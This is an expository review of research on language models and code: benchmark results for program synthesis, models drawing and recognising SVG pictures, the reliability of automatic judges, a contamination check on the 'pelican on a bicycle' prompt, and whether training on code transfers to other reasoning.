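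With four solved examples in the prompt, the largest model solved 33.4% of the test problems, counting a problem as solved if any of its programs gave the right answer. Fine-tuning on about 19,000 similar problems raised this to 81.2%. The same model reached 83.8%, the paper's best result, when writing in the special-purpose language. A fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters solved 74.7%, more than twice the largest model's score without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning evidently mattered much more than size, so the high scores may mostly reflect familiarity with how such problems usually go.

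Austin and colleagues also asked the fine-tuned model to explain correct programs. In one problem, John has 4 apples, 7 oranges and 3 pears, and loses 2 oranges. The program correctly gives 12. Two of the three explanations they printed were right, but the third counted 4 oranges instead of 7 and ended with 9 fruits. On a harder problem about diluting acid, a hint to calculate the volume of acid raised the model's success rate from under 10% to 40%, but the model incorrectly explained the line of the program that deals with the acid.

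These mistakes are weak evidence that the model didn't understand its programs, because there are only a few examples and the model was fine-tuned to write programs, not to explain them.

### Drawing with code

A program can also draw. SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) is a text format for pictures, common on the web, that lists shapes with their positions and colors. This file draws a crude bicycle:

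```xml
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 60" fill="none" stroke="black">
  <circle cx="25" cy="42" r="14"/>
  <circle cx="75" cy="42" r="14"/>
  <path d="M25 42 L42 20 L66 20 L75 42
           M42 20 L50 42 L66 20 M25 42 L50 42"/>
</svg>
```

The circles are the wheels, and the path is the frame. `cx` and `cy` are the distances of a wheel's center from the left and top edges. The author has to know that a bicycle's wheels are level and that its frame reaches them, because SVG doesn't require either.

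*A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) used drawing programs to find out what models can learn about the visible world from text alone. It tested GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5, none of which could take images as input. The models could list the color of every pixel in a picture only poorly. Code was a better choice because it can describe a picture briefly and the models had seen a lot of it in training.

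The models wrote code in four programming languages to draw 1,500 arrangements of shapes, 1,000 common objects and 1,000 scenes from photo captions. CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a caption, rated each drawing against all the captions of the same type. A drawing's score was the rank of its true caption, from 100% for first place to 0% for last, so random drawings would average 50%.

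The models did best on shapes, worse on objects and worst on scenes. They could draw some unusual combinations, such as a birthday cake in the shape of a car. They had trouble when several shapes had to fit together in a particular way, and they often left out part of a scene or failed to make objects touch the surfaces they should rest on. All of them drew digits poorly.

A poor first drawing sometimes understated what the model could do. The researchers repeatedly gave a model its own code, told it that the code did not accurately represent the concept, and asked it to improve the code. After 20 rounds, GPT-3.5 drew nearly as well as GPT-4. Revising the code this way worked better than picking the best of 20 separate attempts, even though the model was never shown the pictures.

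Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues also trained a vision system on the models' drawings. A simple classifier built on this system identified 36.2% of photographs from 1,000 categories, compared with 4.4% for one built on an untrained system. But a system trained on fractals, which don't depict anything, reached 23.9%, and one trained on abstract computer-generated textures reached 44.8%, so the result isn't strong evidence that the drawings captured how things look.

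### Recognizing a drawing from its code

The same study tested recognition with sketches that people had made in a drawing program within two minutes. The software recorded each sketch as code, without the comments and names that often reveal what ordinary code draws. The models then had to choose what the code showed from five options:

| Model | Objects (162 sketches) | Scenes (113 sketches) |
|---|---|---|
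| GPT-3.5, older version | 13.6% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5, newer version | 22.8% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4 | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Guessing | 20% | 20% |

With so few sketches, only the 38.0% is clearly better than guessing. Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that, unlike people, models can fail to recognize things that they draw very well. The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the models drew their own typical versions of each thing but had to recognize strangers' hurried sketches. They also received each sketch as a list of coordinates, and few people could recognize a sofa from coordinates without seeing the drawing.

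*Can Large Language Models Understand Symbolic Graphics Programs?* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger test made from 1,085 SVG files. GPT-4o wrote four multiple-choice questions from each rendered image, and people checked them. The models had to answer from the code alone. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 67.4% right, compared with 25% for guessing.

Claude correctly answered 89.1% of the questions about color but only 50.5% of those about what the whole picture showed. We might expect this gap because an SVG file specifies its colors directly, while a model has to put many shapes together to recognize a bicycle.

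Claude may have seen some of the files in training, so Qiu and colleagues moved or rotated the drawings slightly. This changed nearly every coordinate in the code but not what the picture showed. Claude's score fell only to 67.0% for moved drawings and 64.9% for drawings that were also rotated. A model that had memorized the files as text would probably have done much worse.

The models failed almost completely on handwritten-style digits, which people recognize at a glance. GPT-4o identified 13.0% of them, while guessing would identify 10%. Each digit was an irregular outline, so a 1 was a long thin loop and a 0 included a rounder one. The drawings had no separate parts, such as wheels or a handlebar, from which a model could work out the rest. This suggests that the models scored better on other pictures by reasoning from recognizable parts rather than forming anything like a mental image.

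### What newer models can draw

Scores on drawing have risen quickly. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) included prompts that require particular colors, positions and numbers of objects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extra time to reason, scored 90.5 out of 100 for giving each object the right color. By 2025 the best models had largely overcome the difficulty of matching colors to objects, at least for simple objects. Codex had a similar difficulty matching operations to variables.

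Zhou, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?*, compared GPT-6-Astra, which drew by writing JavaScript, with two of OpenAI's dedicated image generators. For each of 200 prompts, a model went through a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the finished picture. These are the shares of questions with a "yes":

| Type of prompt | GPT-6-Astra, with code | gpt-image-1 | gpt-image-2 |
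|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 76.5% | 76.8% | 85.4% |
| People and other living things | 81.1% | 80.1% | 93.6% |
| Objects | 82.0% | 67.1% | 87.0% |
| Illustrations | 88.5% | 74.7% | 92.4% |
| Designs and diagrams | 94.6% | 58.1% | 94.4% |
| All | 85.8% | 68.8% | 90.7% |

The agent normally looked at its drawing after each step, but it still scored 83.0% when it couldn't see the picture, so it could evidently predict fairly well where its shapes would end up. Its pictures were much more complete than convincing. When a model compared whole pictures of people and other living things, Astra's beat gpt-image-1's only 6% of the time.

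Astra's drawings are evidence that it can turn a description into exact positions and sizes. Unlike the 2024 drawings, they don't show what a model can learn from text alone, because Astra can also take in images.

Zhou and colleagues also tried the reverse task. The agent first redrew 200 images as SVG code, without knowing the questions. It then answered a question about each image in a fresh session. It got 74.0% right from the original image, 69.0% from the code and 65.0% from the picture that the code produced. In one case, it correctly counted four buttons from the code but only three from the photograph. This task is easier than Qiu and colleagues' test because the agent was reading code it had written itself. With 200 questions, the four-point advantage of the code over its picture could be due to chance.

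All 22 models in *SVGenius* (2025) did worse as the SVG files became more complex, and *GeoGramBench* (2025) reports a similar decline for geometry questions about figures given as code. Training a model to convert both pictures into SVG code and code into pictures seems to help. In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), a model that learned both tasks was better at answering questions from the code alone than a model that learned only one.

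### Deciding whether it is a bicycle

Rendering an SVG file shows that it produces a picture, but not that the picture shows a bicycle. If the front wheel's `cy` in the file above were 20 instead of 42, the wheel would hang in the air, level with the seat, and the file would still render. A person or another model has to look at the result, so the score also depends on how well that judge understands bicycles.

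In *SVGFaith*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably automatic judges can tell whether a drawing matches its prompt. They built pairs of drawings in which one matched the prompt and the other broke it in a single respect. CLIP rated the right drawing higher in only 45.5% of the pairs about where objects were, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Another judge, HPS v2.1, got every pair about the number of objects right, but only 44.7% of the pairs in which the prompt ruled something out, as in "a table with no cup".

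These results affect how we should read the 2024 study, in which Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues scored drawings with CLIP. They found that CLIP's rankings agreed well with people's (a correlation of 0.82). CLIP may therefore be adequate for judging whether a drawing resembles a bicycle, but it is a poor guide to whether a cat is on the bicycle or under it.

People don't always agree either. In another part of *SVGFaith*, three people compared 2,000 pairs of real drawings, choosing one drawing or a tie for each pair. Many of the pairs were deliberately close, and any two of the three people agreed 71.2% of the time.

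Model judges can also be too generous to drawings by strong models. In 31 pairs where people preferred another drawing to one by Claude Opus 4.6, a large Qwen judge agreed in only 6, called 21 a tie and preferred Claude's drawing in 4. The sample is small, and Liang and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. Asking about one requirement at a time helped somewhat. Their own method, in which a model split each prompt into yes-or-no questions, matched people's preferences in 88.0% of pairs, compared with 85.0% for a single question about the whole prompt.

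A weak judge also makes contamination harder to detect. In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) began asking models to draw an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle, partly because their training data was unlikely to contain one. The prompt became so well known that people suspected companies of training on it. In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) had seven models draw 48 combinations of animals and vehicles three times each, and another model judged the drawings. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48, and no company's model drew it significantly better than expected from that model's other drawings.

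This makes heavy training on that one prompt unlikely. However, the test would probably have missed an advantage smaller than about 0.6 points on the judge's five-point scale. It also couldn't detect whether a company had trained its model on SVG drawings in general, because that training would improve all 48 drawings together.

### Whether coding scores predict other scores

Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that models rank in much the same order on drawing as on writing code. This may be due to transfer, where practice in one skill improves another. But the rankings would also be similar without transfer if the companies with the most data and computing power trained their models harder on everything.

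Researchers use factor analysis to study how scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. They start with a table of models and their scores, and look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations. If a single number for each model predicts most of its scores, the benchmarks share a general factor.

Several studies have found a general factor in language models' benchmark scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the figure was 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, including HumanEval. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis in which a general factor accounted for 65.6%. It also describes another analysis,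 of 29 models, that found separate factors for comprehension, language modeling and reasoning.

In the analysis of 29 models, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, so a general factor probably reflects model size in part. A high coding score can still be a useful sign that a model will do well on other tasks, but the correlation between coding scores and other scores doesn't show that the tasks use the same abilities.

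*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult academic knowledge, and suggests that the two are nearly independent. This is very weak evidence, because the analysis included any pair of benchmarks with at least five models in common. With only five models, the true correlation could be anywhere between about -0.87 and 0.89. HumanEval scores also can't predict much among leading models, since nearly all of these models score close to 100%.

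### Adding code to the training data

To test whether training on code improves reasoning outside programming, researchers have to train otherwise similar models with and without code. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) reports an early comparison of two models with 2.6 billion parameters, one trained on text and code and the other only on text. The model trained on both did better on most reasoning tasks, even though most of the tasks had nothing to do with programming.

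Later studies found more mixed results. Petty (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, trained some models with code in place of text and others with code added to the same amount of text. More code improved performance on mathematics and on tasks with a structured output, such as translating a sentence into a logical formula, but it could harm performance on tasks about grammar or facts about the world.

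*The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared training mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code. Models with one billion parameters tended to score lower on two tests of everyday physical reasoning when trained on more code (correlations of -0.94 and -0.77), and higher on a test of social reasoning (0.51). With only three proportions of code, a strong correlation means that the scores moved fairly steadily in one direction, but the change may have been small.

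Models that can code may solve a reasoning problem by writing a program. *Dolma* (2024), which compared models with 0%, 5% and 15% code in their training data, points out that they can do this even when the task doesn't involve code. A higher mathematics score might then mean that the model has gained a way to calculate rather than become better at reasoning in words.

The largest controlled study here, *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026), used about ten trillion tokens of training data. It separated pure code, with the comments and explanations removed, from mixed material such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. One model was trained on all the data, and another was trained on the same number of tokens but with more of everything else in place of the pure code.

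Pure code greatly improved programming but lowered mathematics scores by 14.4% overall. Mathematics scores fell mainly on difficult problems and only slightly on school-level ones. Zhao, Fang and colleagues conclude that pure code does not improve reasoning in general, and that earlier studies may have credited code with benefits that partly came from the explanations around it.

The model trained without pure code had more mathematical text in its place, so the 14.4% figure mostly shows that code is a poor substitute for mathematics when the amount of training is fixed. It doesn't show that learning to program makes a model worse at mathematics. Both models kept the mixed material, so this experiment can't show how much that material helped. It is still plausible that explanations matter, since Bender and Koller's Java learner lacked this kind of help.

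Training on programs that draw pictures may help with other tasks too. Qiu and colleagues added descriptions of SVG pictures, paired with their code, to a general fine-tuning set for an eight-billion-parameter model. Its score on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K rose from 48.2% to as much as 51.5%, and its score on AGIEval, a collection of human exams, rose from 23.7% to as much as 31.6%. The comparison model was trained on the general set alone, so some of the gain might have come from extra training of any kind.

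### Practice in one subject, tests in another

Reinforcement learning gives a more direct test of transfer, because researchers can train a model on one subject and test it on others. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) did this with programming. A model already trained to follow instructions improved on most other subjects. A base model's scores declined, but part of the decline may have had nothing to do with reasoning, because the model often answered in a rigid format that made its answers hard to extract.

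In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on algorithmic tasks raised performance by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry. This suggests that following a procedure carefully helps in more than one subject.

In other experiments, the benefit depended heavily on the subject. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training on other subjects, but hardly improved at logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables. Within programming, scores on HumanEval and MBPP rose much more readily than scores on the harder LiveCodeBench. The paper's explanation is that models' original training includes a lot of mathematics and code, so almost any practice can bring those skills out.

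In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model with four billion parameters improved from 21.3% to 30.3% on a logic test after training on mathematics, and from 21.1% to 97.7% after training on logic. The model could evidently learn to solve these problems, but training on mathematics taught it very little about them.
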